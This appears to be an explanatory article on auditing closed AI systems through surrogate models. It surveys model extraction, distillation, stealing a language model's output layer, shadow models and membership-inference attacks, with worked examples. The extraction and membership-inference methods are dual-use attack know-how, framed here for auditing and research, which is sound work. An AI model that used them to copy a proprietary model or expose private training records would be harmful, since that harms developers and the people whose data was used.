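# Training surrogate models on sampled outputs to audit closed AI systems

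## What a surrogate model is and what auditors hope to learn from one

A surrogate model is a model that an auditor studies in place of a closed AI system, called the target model. The auditor can only send inputs to the target and read its outputs, but can inspect the inside of the surrogate. To build a surrogate, the auditor usually sends the target many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a new model to reproduce them. The auditor then examines how the surrogate works and treats the findings as evidence about the target, though how much weight this evidence deserves is disputed.

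Much of the technique comes from computer security, where it is usually called model theft. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who queries a remote model, builds a copy, and then runs attacks on the copy that require access to a model's parameters. An auditor builds a copy in the same way, but uses it to examine the original model rather than attack it.

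### What an auditor can see

A surrogate is attractive because many audit tools need more than a model's outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs, sends them and analyses the outputs. White-box access is unrestricted. The auditor can see the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input) and the gradients (how much the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly), and can also fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access is any partial view of the internals. The paper also defines outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

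Black-box access is enough for test sets, handwritten attacks and trial-and-error searches. It rules out attacks that use gradients to find the most damaging input change, fine-tuning to bring out dormant harmful abilities, and most of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a behaviour. Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading systems had been mostly black-box. Auditors can run white-box tools on a surrogate instead, but a surrogate cannot supply the developer's documents or internal test results.

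How much a black-box auditor sees depends on the interface, and some interfaces return only a single number. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested audits of models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. The auditor could submit patient descriptions, each with 25 clinical variables, and received one risk score per patient.

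Language models return text, and a few interfaces also return log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced and to the most likely alternatives. Log-probabilities have become scarcer. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them for Google's Gemini models, with up to 20 alternatives per token. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they had vanished (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was working as intended. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the log-probability settings unless they have switched reasoning off, which is possible with smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

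Sources conflict on whether older models give users log-probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither exposes them. But developers posting in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from several GPT-5 models, though asking for two or more alternatives often caused a server error.

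Full reasoning is even rarer. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, but Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns it in raw form. Users get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise describes GPT-5.5's reasoning as hidden, with a summary available on request. An auditor who trains a surrogate on Claude's visible reasoning would therefore be training it partly on another model's writing.

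Researchers differ on whether "black-box" access includes output probabilities, which affects comparisons between studies. Casper and colleagues count sampling probabilities as grey-box information, while Chlenski and colleagues treat log-probabilities from an interface as part of black-box access. An auditor who gets only text has less information than either label might suggest.

### Four kinds of surrogate

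People use the word "surrogate" for several quite different things, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the rest.

An extracted copy is made by model extraction, which reconstructs a model's function, or some of its parameters, from its answers to queries. The copy is meant to match the target, at the extreme by returning the same output on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for two-layer networks by solving for the weights directly. For larger networks, they trained the copy on the target's answers, but argued that such training is poorly suited to producing a truly faithful copy.

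A distilled student is a model trained to imitate the outputs of another model, its teacher. In the classic form, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, not just its top answer. The student can be far smaller than the teacher. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reports a trial in which BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, was the student of HateBERT, a classifier treated as closed for the test. A measure of unfairness computed on the student matched the same measure on HateBERT after roughly 500 to 750 queries. The researchers found that this was too many queries for the student to guide their audit, so they gave it a minor role instead.

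Extraction and distillation overlap, and many surrogates could be described as either. Each surrogate in Liu and Yang's study is a formula, a sum of simple terms fitted to the target's risk scores. The median formula has 128 terms. One kind of term is zero below a threshold, such as a given age, and rises or falls steadily above it. Auditors can read such a model term by term, without interpretability tools.

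A shadow model imitates the target's training. The auditor trains it on data of their choosing, with a recipe as close as possible to the developer's, to measure the effect of including or leaving out a particular item. The main use is membership inference, which tests whether a given item was in the target's training set. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes membership inference among the attacks that extract information about data from a model. An auditor can train a shadow model without any of the target's outputs, but needs a good guess at how the developer trained the target.

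The simplest option is to use an existing open model without further training. Chlenski and colleagues tested, for example, how well Qwen 2.5-14B, whose weights anyone can download, explains the answers of OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. Any similarity between two such models comes from what their separate training had in common. Much academic interpretability research relies on this kind of surrogate without using the word, since researchers study small open models in the hope that the findings apply to large closed ones.

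### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the target, whether or not either is right. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which is how often a model's answers match the true labels. A surrogate can be very accurate and still be a bad surrogate if it often disagrees with the target.

Accuracy figures alone don't determine fidelity. If two classifiers each answer 80 of the same 100 yes/no questions correctly, they could agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of them. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they agree on all 100 questions, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer. If their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 40 questions and agree on 60. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 68.

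Better models narrow the range, but high agreement can still be misleading. If the target is right 95% of the time and the surrogate is always right, they agree on 95% of cases, but the surrogate reproduces none of the target's errors, so an auditor who searched it for them would find nothing. The cases where the target goes wrong matter most for an audit, and an overall agreement rate gives them very little weight.

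Perfect fidelity is hard to reach even when the copier has the target's complete training data and its training settings. *Beyond Slow Signs* mentions an experiment in which the best copy made under these conditions agreed with the target only 93.4% of the time.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the auditor measures it on. Jagielski and colleagues define it over a chosen distribution of inputs, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone looking for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) should measure agreement on altered inputs. For membership inference, ordinary data is enough if it includes the outliers. A surrogate with high fidelity on everyday questions may diverge badly from the original model on unusual ones, so a single fidelity figure is of little use unless the auditor also reports the inputs behind it.

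### Log-probabilities, log-odds and R-squared

Comparing only two models' answers discards a lot of information. Both may answer "yes" even though one gives "yes" a probability of 51% and the other 99%, a difference that their log-probabilities would show.

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. A certain outcome has a log-probability of 0, and less likely outcomes have negative log-probabilities. In Dong's example, a model must label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for neutral, −4.8219 for positive and −5.6293 for negative, which correspond to probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

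The log-odds between two answers are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, or one log-probability minus the other. For neutral against positive, that is −0.0214 − (−4.8219), or about 4.8, so neutral is roughly 120 times as likely as positive under the model. On a yes/no question, log-odds of 0 mean an even split, 1 means about 73% for yes, 2 about 88%, and −1 about 27%.

Chlenski and colleagues prefer log-odds for a reason that goes beyond convenience. A language model ends its computation with a long list of numbers, call it *z*, which represents the input so far. Each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed list, *u*. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (a dot product) to score the token, then converts the scores into probabilities. In logarithms:

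log P(yes) = *z* · *u*(yes) − *C*

The constant *C* depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, and an interface that reveals only the top few never gives it away. But *C* is the same for every token, so it drops out of a subtraction:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = *z* · (*u*(yes) − *u*(no))

The log-odds therefore provide an exact measurement of the model's final internal state along one direction, even to someone without access to its internals. That state usually has thousands of dimensions, so two models could match along this direction and differ in every other.

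To compare a surrogate with its target, researchers collect both models' log-odds on the same inputs and compute R-squared, the share of the variation in the target's values that the surrogate's values account for. Liu and Yang report a mean R-squared of 0.976 for their surrogates. They also report an average gap of 0.126 in log-odds, equivalent to the difference between predicting a patient's risk as 50% and as about 53%.

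The second figure is useful because R-squared can overstate how closely a surrogate matches its target. Chlenski and colleagues use the squared correlation, which ignores scale. A surrogate whose log-odds were always exactly double the target's would score a perfect 1, even though it would give 88% wherever the target gave 73%. R-squared also depends on the mix of inputs. If half the questions are obvious yeses and half are obvious noes, any two competent models will correlate strongly just by getting them right, even if the smaller variations in their confidence are unrelated.

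### What auditors ask of a surrogate

An auditor may first want to know whether the surrogate is uncertain about the same cases as the target. The models' log-odds are direct evidence of this. Membership inference depends on this shared uncertainty because it uses the confidence of a model's predictions.

An auditor also hopes that failures found in the surrogate, such as a blind spot, a bias or a successful attack, will exist in the target. Casper and colleagues list one version of this, the transfer attack, among the techniques open to a black-box auditor. The auditor develops the attack on one model and then tries it on another. A major advantage of transferred attacks is that the auditor can check them with one more query to the target.

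Internal signals are the hardest to check, but one of them, attribution, can be tested from outside. Attribution is the change in a model's log-odds when part of the input is removed. If a model answers a question about a passage with log-odds of 3 for yes, and deleting one sentence lowers that to 1, the sentence has an attribution of 2. An auditor can measure this on both models wherever log-probabilities are available. Activations and weights cannot be compared this way, and behaviour does not determine them. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a common type of network, multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number does not change what the network does. Queries can at best identify a family of networks that all behave alike. This rescaling is harmless, but it means that even a copy with perfect fidelity may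 differ internally from the target.

There are two main views on whether studying a surrogate amounts to an audit. Liu and Yang's results support the view that a surrogate built from queries alone can do much of an audit's work, provided the auditor checks each problem it reveals on the target itself. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous scrutiny requires access to the model's internals and the developer's records, which queries cannot replace. Chlenski and colleagues take a position between these two. They want auditors to measure a surrogate's validity for the specific claim they intend to make, rather than assume it.

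## How a closed model is copied from its answers

An auditor can copy some simple models exactly, because a few dozen answers provide enough equations to solve for every parameter. No known method does this for a large language model, so the auditor has to train a surrogate that approximates the target by imitating its answers. How closely the surrogate matches the target depends heavily on what the interface returns and which questions the auditor asks.

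### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is the easiest model to copy. It is commonly used to predict yes/no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total, the log-odds for yes, into a probability. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that anyone who receives the probabilities can work backwards to the weights.

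Suppose the target has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and an intercept of 0.5, none of which the auditor knows:

log-odds = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5

The auditor sends three queries and converts each probability back into log-odds.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 92.4% | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 |

At (0, 0) the weights multiply zeros, so the log-odds equal the intercept, 0.5. Changing only the first input to 1 raises the log-odds by 2, so the first weight is 2. Changing only the second input to 1 lowers them by 1, so the second weight is −1. The auditor now has the whole model and can calculate, without querying it again, that it would return 81.8% at (1, 1).

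A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough if none is redundant. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy the logistic regressions in their tests. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on how much data the target was trained on. Rounding the returned probabilities does make the copy less accurate. If the interface in the example rounded to whole percentages, the same three queries would give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98.

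Querying a neural network also yields equations, but there is no formula for solving them. Tramèr and colleagues instead used a program that adjusts the copy's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the target's. The program can get stuck on a copy that is only nearly right. Their test network had 2,225 unknown parameters. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with it on 98.2% of test cases and 94.3% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, agreement exceeded 99.9% on both.

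Jagielski and colleagues' exact method for two-layer networks avoids this search. Each hidden neuron's output is zero until its input crosses a threshold, then rises in a straight line. As the copier moves the network's input steadily in one direction, the network's output traces a series of straight segments. Each bend between segments is a point where one neuron switches on or off. From the change in slope there, the copier can work out that neuron's incoming weights, except for their sign, which takes a further step. Once the copier has the first layer, it finds the second by solving another set of linear equations. The method needs raw scores at 64-bit precision, which are far more precise than those current language-model interfaces return.

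Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some small networks are practically impossible to copy. A network with nine hidden neurons can output zero on all but one of the 16.8 million combinations of three pixel values. A copier has to search the combinations for the exception, and until then the network looks identical to one that always outputs zero. The same limit applies to every method in this section, because a copier has no data about behaviour that the queries never trigger.

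Even an inexact copy can be good enough for some white-box tools. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a model that identified 40 people from photographs. An existing privacy attack reconstructs a person's face by searching for the image that the model matches to that person with the highest probability. The attack needed about 20,600 queries through the model's interface to reconstruct one face, or around 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy, then ran the attack on the copy without querying the real model again. The reconstructed faces were visually indistinguishable from those obtained with the real model.

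### When the interface returns only labels

If the model in the example returned only labels, the same three queries would produce "yes", "yes" and "no", as would countless other models. More queries would rule out some of these models but never identify the original. For instance, doubling every parameter gives log-odds of 4*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 1. This model returns the same label as the original on every input, yet its probability at (1, 0) is 99.3% instead of 92.4%. The labels therefore contain no information about how confident the model is overall.

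The model's answers reveal the boundary between yes and no. With *x*₁ fixed at 0, the model answers "yes" at *x*₂ = 0 and "no" at *x*₂ = 1, so its answer changes somewhere in between. Ten rounds of testing the midpoint and discarding the half without the change locate it at 0.5, to within 0.001. A similar search with *x*₂ fixed at 0 finds a second boundary point at *x*₁ = −0.25. Because the boundary is a straight line, these two points determine it.

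This takes many more queries. An earlier method by Lowd and Meek, based on such searches, needed about 2,050 queries for the logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues copied with an average of 41.

### Accuracy extraction and fidelity extraction

People who copy a model may want accuracy, meaning correct answers, or fidelity, meaning the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. Someone stealing an image classifier to avoid paying for it wants accuracy, and would welcome a copy that corrected some of the original's mistakes. Auditors need fidelity, but most of the earlier research that Jagielski and colleagues reviewed was aimed at accuracy.

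A copy can agree with its target because it learned from the target's answers, or simply because both models are good at the same task. In one experiment, the target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. A copy was trained on the target's answers to 1.3 million public photographs, and a control model of the same design was trained on the labels that came with those photographs. On the five most likely labels for each image, the copy agreed with the target 96.2% of the time. The control model, which had never seen the target's answers, agreed with it 95.1% of the time. Nearly all of the agreement therefore came from both models being good at the task, but without the control, an auditor would have attributed it to copying.

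### Choosing the queries

Queries cost money, and some improve the surrogate much more than others. Active learning means choosing each new query based on what the surrogate has learned so far. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simple version on models that return only labels. They trained a surrogate on a first batch of random queries, picked new queries near its current decision boundary, where it was least certain, and retrained it on the enlarged set. After 827 queries on average, the surrogate matched the target on more than 99% of inputs.

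A surrogate can also be confidently wrong, and this method would miss such cases. *AID* (2021) addresses the problem in a benign setting. A hospital subscribes to a disease-prediction service and wants to understand its predictions without uploading every patient's record. The most useful records to send are those on which the service and the hospital's surrogate disagree, but the hospital can't identify them without querying the service. AID trains a second, smaller model on past queries, where the disagreements are already known, to predict which of the remaining patients would produce disagreement.

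The researchers tested AID on 46,433 hospital records. The service was their own neural network, which predicted death and ten diseases. With the same number of queries, up to 5,000, queries chosen by AID produced better and more consistent surrogates than random queries. But the researchers measured how well the surrogates predicted what actually happened to the patients, so the results are evidence of accuracy rather than fidelity to the service.

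*AID* also compares random and chosen queries theoretically. Let γ be the smallest gap between the target's probabilities for yes and no on any input. The number of queries needed to reach a given rate of agreement grows with 1/γ⁴ if they are random, and roughly with 1/γ² if they are chosen. If γ is 0.1, these terms are 10,000 and 100, before other factors. The proof assumes that every chosen query comes from the region of disagreement, which AID can only estimate, so the reduction in queries will be smaller in practice.

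Query selection has recently been used to copy language models that grade other models' responses. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses responses that differ from one another, that the surrogate scores with low confidence, and that may expose a bias in the grader. It also gets extra training data by using the target's separate scores for two responses to infer which one the target would prefer in a direct comparison, since the two methods agree about 89% of the time. The targets included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best surrogates were 87.0% accurate in comparing pairs, but only 73.3% accurate in assigning scores.

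Unlabelled data can also reduce the number of queries needed. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. A copy trained on 250 of the classifier's answers agreed with it 54% of the time. When they also trained the copy on guessed labels for the remaining photographs, agreement rose to 89%, slightly more than ordinary training achieved with 4,000 answers. The photographs were the ones used to train the classifier, an advantage few auditors would have.

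Some audits may not need a copy. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue that reconstructing a whole model is excessive if the auditor only wants to know whether it treats groups of people differently. Their method queries the target about members of different groups and learns only how the outcomes compare. In their experiments, it estimated unfairness accurately while several different models still fitted all the answers, which they count as a benefit because the owner's model stays confidential. However, an auditor with a new question has to query the target again, whereas a copy can be reused for later tests.

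### Training objectives for language models

To copy a language model, the auditor trains a surrogate to give high probability to text the target would write. Training adjusts the surrogate to reduce a number called the loss, and which loss the auditor uses depends on what the interface returns.

The most informative option uses soft labels, the target's probabilities for every possible next token. Write *T*(*v*) for the probability that the target gives to token *v*, and *S*(*v*) for the surrogate's. At each position in the text, the loss is

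soft loss = − Σᵥ *T*(*v*) log *S*(*v*)

Suppose a sentence begins "The loan was", and the target gives 70% to "approved", 20% to "denied" and 10% to "delayed", while the surrogate gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.887. It reaches its minimum, 0.802, when the surrogate's probabilities match the target's. Copiers sometimes flatten the target's probabilities first by raising each to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling them to add to 1. With τ = 2, the target's probabilities become 52%, 28% and 20%, so the less likely words have more influence on training.

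Most closed language models return only text, so the auditor has to use hard labels, the tokens that the target actually wrote. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

hard loss = − Σₜ log *S*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Each term is small if the surrogate gave high probability to the target's next token, given the prompt and the text so far. In the loan example, the loss is 0.693 if the target wrote "approved", 1.204 if it wrote "denied" and 1.609 if it wrote "delayed". The average, weighted by how often the target writes each word, is 0.887, the same as the soft loss. Training on sampled text therefore leads to the same result in the long run, but it takes many samples. Even with 100 continuations of the same opening, the auditor's estimate of the 70% probability of "approved" would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

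The sampling also has to be random. Many interfaces let users set the randomness to zero, which makes the target always write its most likely token. Every sample would then read "The loan was approved", and training would push the surrogate towards 100% for "approved". An auditor who collects responses this way can still learn what the target usually writes, but gets almost no evidence about its uncertainty.

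Another weakness of both losses is that they train the surrogate only to continue text written by the target. When the surrogate later writes on its own, an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike any it saw in training, which makes further mistakes more likely. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the surrogate on text it wrote itself. The auditor can score that text using the target's probabilities if the target returns them, but if it returns only text, the auditor needs another way to compare the two models' writing.

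*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes three methods that compare the surrogate's responses with the target's. In GAD, both models answer the same prompt, and a third model, the discriminator, learns to tell their responses apart. The surrogate then trains to write responses that the discriminator rates as more like the target's. The surrogate and discriminator train in turns, so the discriminator becomes stricter as the surrogate improves. SODA, a simpler method, pairs each of the target's responses with one from the surrogate and trains the surrogate to prefer the target's. It collects the surrogate's responses only once, at the start. LoRD draws several responses from the surrogate, uses the target's response to help judge which are better, and repeats the process as the surrogate changes.

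### Recovering the output layer

Imitating a model does not reveal its weights. But Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that a copier could recover the weights of one layer, the output layer. This layer holds a fixed list of numbers for each token, which the model combines with its final internal state to score that token.

The attack is possible because the vocabulary is much larger than the internal state. If a model has three tokens, an internal state of one number, and a table with the entries 1, 2 and −1 for those tokens, its three scores are always a multiple of (1, 2, −1), whatever the prompt. In a model with 100,000 tokens and an internal state of 4,000 numbers, each answer comes with 100,000 scores, but no more than 4,000 answers can be independent of one another, and every further answer is a weighted sum of those. A copier who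 collects enough answers can therefore find the size of the internal state by counting the independent ones. The copier can do this with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that also recovers the table.

The recovered table is one of many that could produce the same scores. In the tiny model, scores of (2, 4, −2) could come from lists of 1, 2 and −1 with an internal state of 2, or from lists of 2, 4 and −2 with an internal state of 1. In larger models, the copier likewise can't tell the true table from a stretched or rotated one, because a matching change to the internal state would leave the scores the same. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to remove the stretching. A language model usually rescales its internal state just before the output layer, which places all the possible states on a sphere. The scores then lie on a stretched sphere, called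 an ellipsoid. The copier can use its shape to work out how much stretching to undo, which leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

The same work extends the analysis one layer deeper, using the difference between a shape's own dimension and the dimension of the space it lies in. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but one number, the angle, specifies any point on it. Similarly, if an earlier layer passes its information through a narrow bottleneck, the internal states can spread across many dimensions while only a few numbers determine them. A copier who estimates how many numbers are needed learns that the bottleneck exists and how wide it is.

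The attack is now mostly of historical interest to auditors because it requires token scores, which the newest OpenAI and Google models mostly no longer return. Even when it works, it reveals only how the model turns its final internal state into words, not how it reached that state.

### Learning low-rank language models

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that a copier can efficiently reproduce a whole language model if the model has low-rank structure. The copier needs only conditional queries, in which it chooses the beginning of a text and receives one random continuation. A text-only interface allows roughly the same queries.

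The structure concerns how the beginning of a text affects what follows. For each position in the text, this can be written as a table with a column for every possible opening and a row for every possible continuation. Each cell contains the probability of that continuation after that opening. Even with only two possible tokens and texts of 40 tokens, the table for the halfway point has more than a million columns and a million rows. The model has rank *S* if, in each of these tables, *S* of the columns are enough to produce all the others as weighted sums. Hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model, have this property. They move at random among *S* hidden states and emit a token at each step, so an opening affects the continuation only through how likely it makes each state.

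Liu and Moitra's algorithm finds a small set of reference openings for each position. To generate text, it represents what it has written so far as a weighted mixture of these openings and updates the weights after every token. Small errors in the weights would normally compound with each token until the text became useless, so the algorithm replaces the mixture at each step with the closest valid probability distribution. Earlier work by Kakade and colleagues required an extra condition that some low-rank models don't meet, and this correction makes that condition unnecessary.

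The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the number of different tokens, the length of the text and the precision required. Doubling the length therefore multiplies both by at most a fixed factor, whereas exponential growth would square them. Being able to choose the openings is essential. Researchers believe that learning hidden Markov models from random samples alone is computationally intractable in general.

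Ajarra and Basu overstate this theorem's implications when they cite it to support their statement that owners of large language models are highly vulnerable to extraction. Liu and Moitra present low-rank models as a simplified setting that is easier to analyse, and they don't show that any modern language model has a small rank. The limited size of the output layer constrains a model's scores, but it doesn't imply a small rank either, because the exponential function that converts scores into probabilities can destroy the linear relationships the theorem needs. Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, cite a proof that, for deep networks with random weights, a broad class of training methods that includes ordinary gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. Real models don't have random weights, so this proof doesn't settle how easily an auditor could copy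 one either.

### How well current methods work

Liu and colleagues' benchmark compares six extraction methods under matched conditions: GAD, SODA, LoRD, SeqKD, QEDKS and Model Leeching. The target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, treated as if it returned only text, and each surrogate started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. SeqKD simply trains the surrogate on the target's responses with the hard loss. QEDKS uses the same loss but generates its own queries, starting from a few initial questions and following up on the answers. Model Leeching puts questions into fixed templates and trains the surrogate only on the answer in each response.

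The benchmark measures each surrogate's average accuracy on six standard tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge. To measure fidelity, it uses BERTScore to compare the meaning of the surrogate's and the target's responses to 3,000 other prompts. A score of 1 means the texts are identical, and unrelated texts typically score about 0.

| Method | Accuracy (%) with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Similarity to target with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
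|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7 / 61.1 / 60.5 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9 / 61.1 / 61.4 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.16 |
| QEDKS | 59.9 / 59.1 / 57.7 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7 / 61.1 / 56.3 | 0.34 / 0.07 / −0.01 |
| LoRD | not tested / 57.4 / not tested | not tested / 0.29 / not tested |
| GAD | not tested / 55.8 / not tested | not tested / 0.15 / not tested |

The more elaborate methods did no better overall than plain imitation. With 1,000 queries, SODA scored about the same as SeqKD, while LoRD and GAD did worse on both measures. GAD had the best score on school mathematics, but more than half of the four-token sequences in its typical response were repeats. GAD may need more data than the benchmark provided.

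A copied model can be accurate without having high fidelity to its target. With 1,000 queries, Model Leeching produced a copy about as accurate as SeqKD's, but the copy's responses barely resembled the target's, presumably because it had learned to give bare answers.

Additional queries often made the copy worse. SeqKD's similarity score fell from 0.34 to 0.14 between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, while the share of repeated sequences rose from 12% to 46%. The extra data may not be the cause, because the researchers didn't adjust their main training settings for each number of queries, and settings that suit 1,000 examples may not suit 10,000. Still, an auditor can't assume that more queries will produce a better copy.

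A bigger gap is that the benchmark gives no scores for the surrogate before training. SeqKD's results were almost the same with 100 queries as with 1,000, and 100 responses probably didn't teach a model of this size much. The surrogate was already a capable assistant made by the same developer as the target, so it probably resembled the target from the start.

A second pair of models in the benchmark supports this suspicion. The target was Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, and the surrogate started as the 7-billion-parameter base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. After 1,000 queries, SeqKD's similarity score was −0.02, compared with 0.34 for the Llama pair. QEDKS scored highest on the Qwen pair, at 0.14. The two pairs differ in more than the surrogate's starting point, so the comparison can't isolate its effect, but it suggests that the choice of starting model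 can matter more than the extraction method.

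## Shadow models and what they reveal about training data

A copy can show an auditor how a closed model behaves, but it doesn't include a list of the data that produced that behaviour. A shadow model imitates the target's training instead, so the auditor knows exactly what data it was trained on. It can disagree with the target on many answers and still be useful, as long as training on a given item changes its behaviour in about the same way as it would change the target's.

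Membership inference can serve several kinds of audit. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, where membership alone can reveal a diagnosis. An author may want to check whether a developer trained on a copyrighted book. An evaluator may need to know whether a test's questions were in the training data, since a model that has already seen them can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

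### Training a classifier on shadow models

Shokri and colleagues studied classifiers that return a probability for each possible category. Such models tend to be more confident about records from their training data than about new ones. The researchers trained a second classifier, the attack model, to recognise the difference:

1. The auditor collects data similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models, each on a different random part of it.
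2. The auditor queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of new records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
3. The auditor trains the attack model to predict these labels from the outputs. Shokri and colleagues used a separate attack model for each category, because typical outputs differ between categories.
4. The auditor queries the target with the record in question and passes the output to the attack model, which predicts "in" or "out".

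In one test, the target model sorted shoppers into 100 groups by which of 600 products they had bought. Google's cloud service had trained it on 10,000 records without revealing the algorithm. The researchers made 20 shadow models by uploading other shoppers' records to the same service. Half the records in the test were members of the target's training data, so random guessing would have had a precision (the share of flagged records that are members) of 50%. The attack's precision was 93.5%, and it found over 99% of the members. Against a model that Amazon's service trained on the same records, the median precision across the groups was 74%.

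The Google model was badly overfitted, meaning it had partly memorised its training records instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. It was 99.9% accurate on its training data but only 66% accurate on other shoppers. Another Google model, which predicted people's income from census data, was about 84% accurate on both its training data and new records, and the attack on it did no better than guessing.

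Shokri and colleagues also tried the attack without any real data for the shadow models. They started with random shopping records, changed a few entries at a time, and kept the changes that raised the target model's confidence. Each record took 156 queries on average. Precision was still 89.6%, but the attack found only 53% of the training records. The researchers warn that this search may fail for more complicated inputs, such as high-resolution images.

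### The likelihood-ratio method

Some items are easy for any model, even one that never trained on them, so high confidence alone is weak evidence of membership. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by comparing the target with shadow models on the same item. In its likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), the auditor trains many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that half of the models have trained on any given item. The auditor then fits one bell curve to the results of the models that trained on the item and another to the results of those that didn't, and calculates how much more likely the target's result is under the first curve than the second.

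Suppose an item's loss averages 1.0 in shadow models that trained on it and 1.6 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The target's loss is 1.1. When the two standard deviations are equal, the likelihood ratio is

ratio = exp[(*x* − μ(out))² / 2σ² − (*x* − μ(in))² / 2σ²]

Here *x* is the target's loss, μ(in) and μ(out) are the two averages, and σ is the standard deviation. The first term is 0.5² / 0.08 = 3.125 and the second is 0.1² / 0.08 = 0.125. The ratio is therefore exp(3), or about 20 to 1 in favour of membership.

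For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct label against all the others combined, instead of the loss, because the log-odds follow a bell curve much more closely.

Training new models on every item in question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also offer a version that needs less because it uses only models that haven't seen the item. It measures how unusual the target's result would be for a non-member. In the example, a loss of 1.1 is 2.5 standard deviations below the non-member average, and a non-member would have a loss that low about 0.6% of the time.

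### How much a positive result proves

The probability that an item with a ratio of 20 to 1 is a member depends on how common members are among the items under test. It is 95% if half of the items are members, 69% if one in ten is, and 17% if one in a hundred is, so false positives matter a great deal when members are rare.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, instead of its average accuracy. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first puts anyone's privacy at real risk. In their tests on a classifier of small photographs, LiRA found 8.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for Shokri and colleagues'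 method.

These figures may still be too favourable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) repeated the attack on photograph classifiers trained with standard techniques against overfitting. The share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and to 0.5% when the target also started from a pre-trained model.

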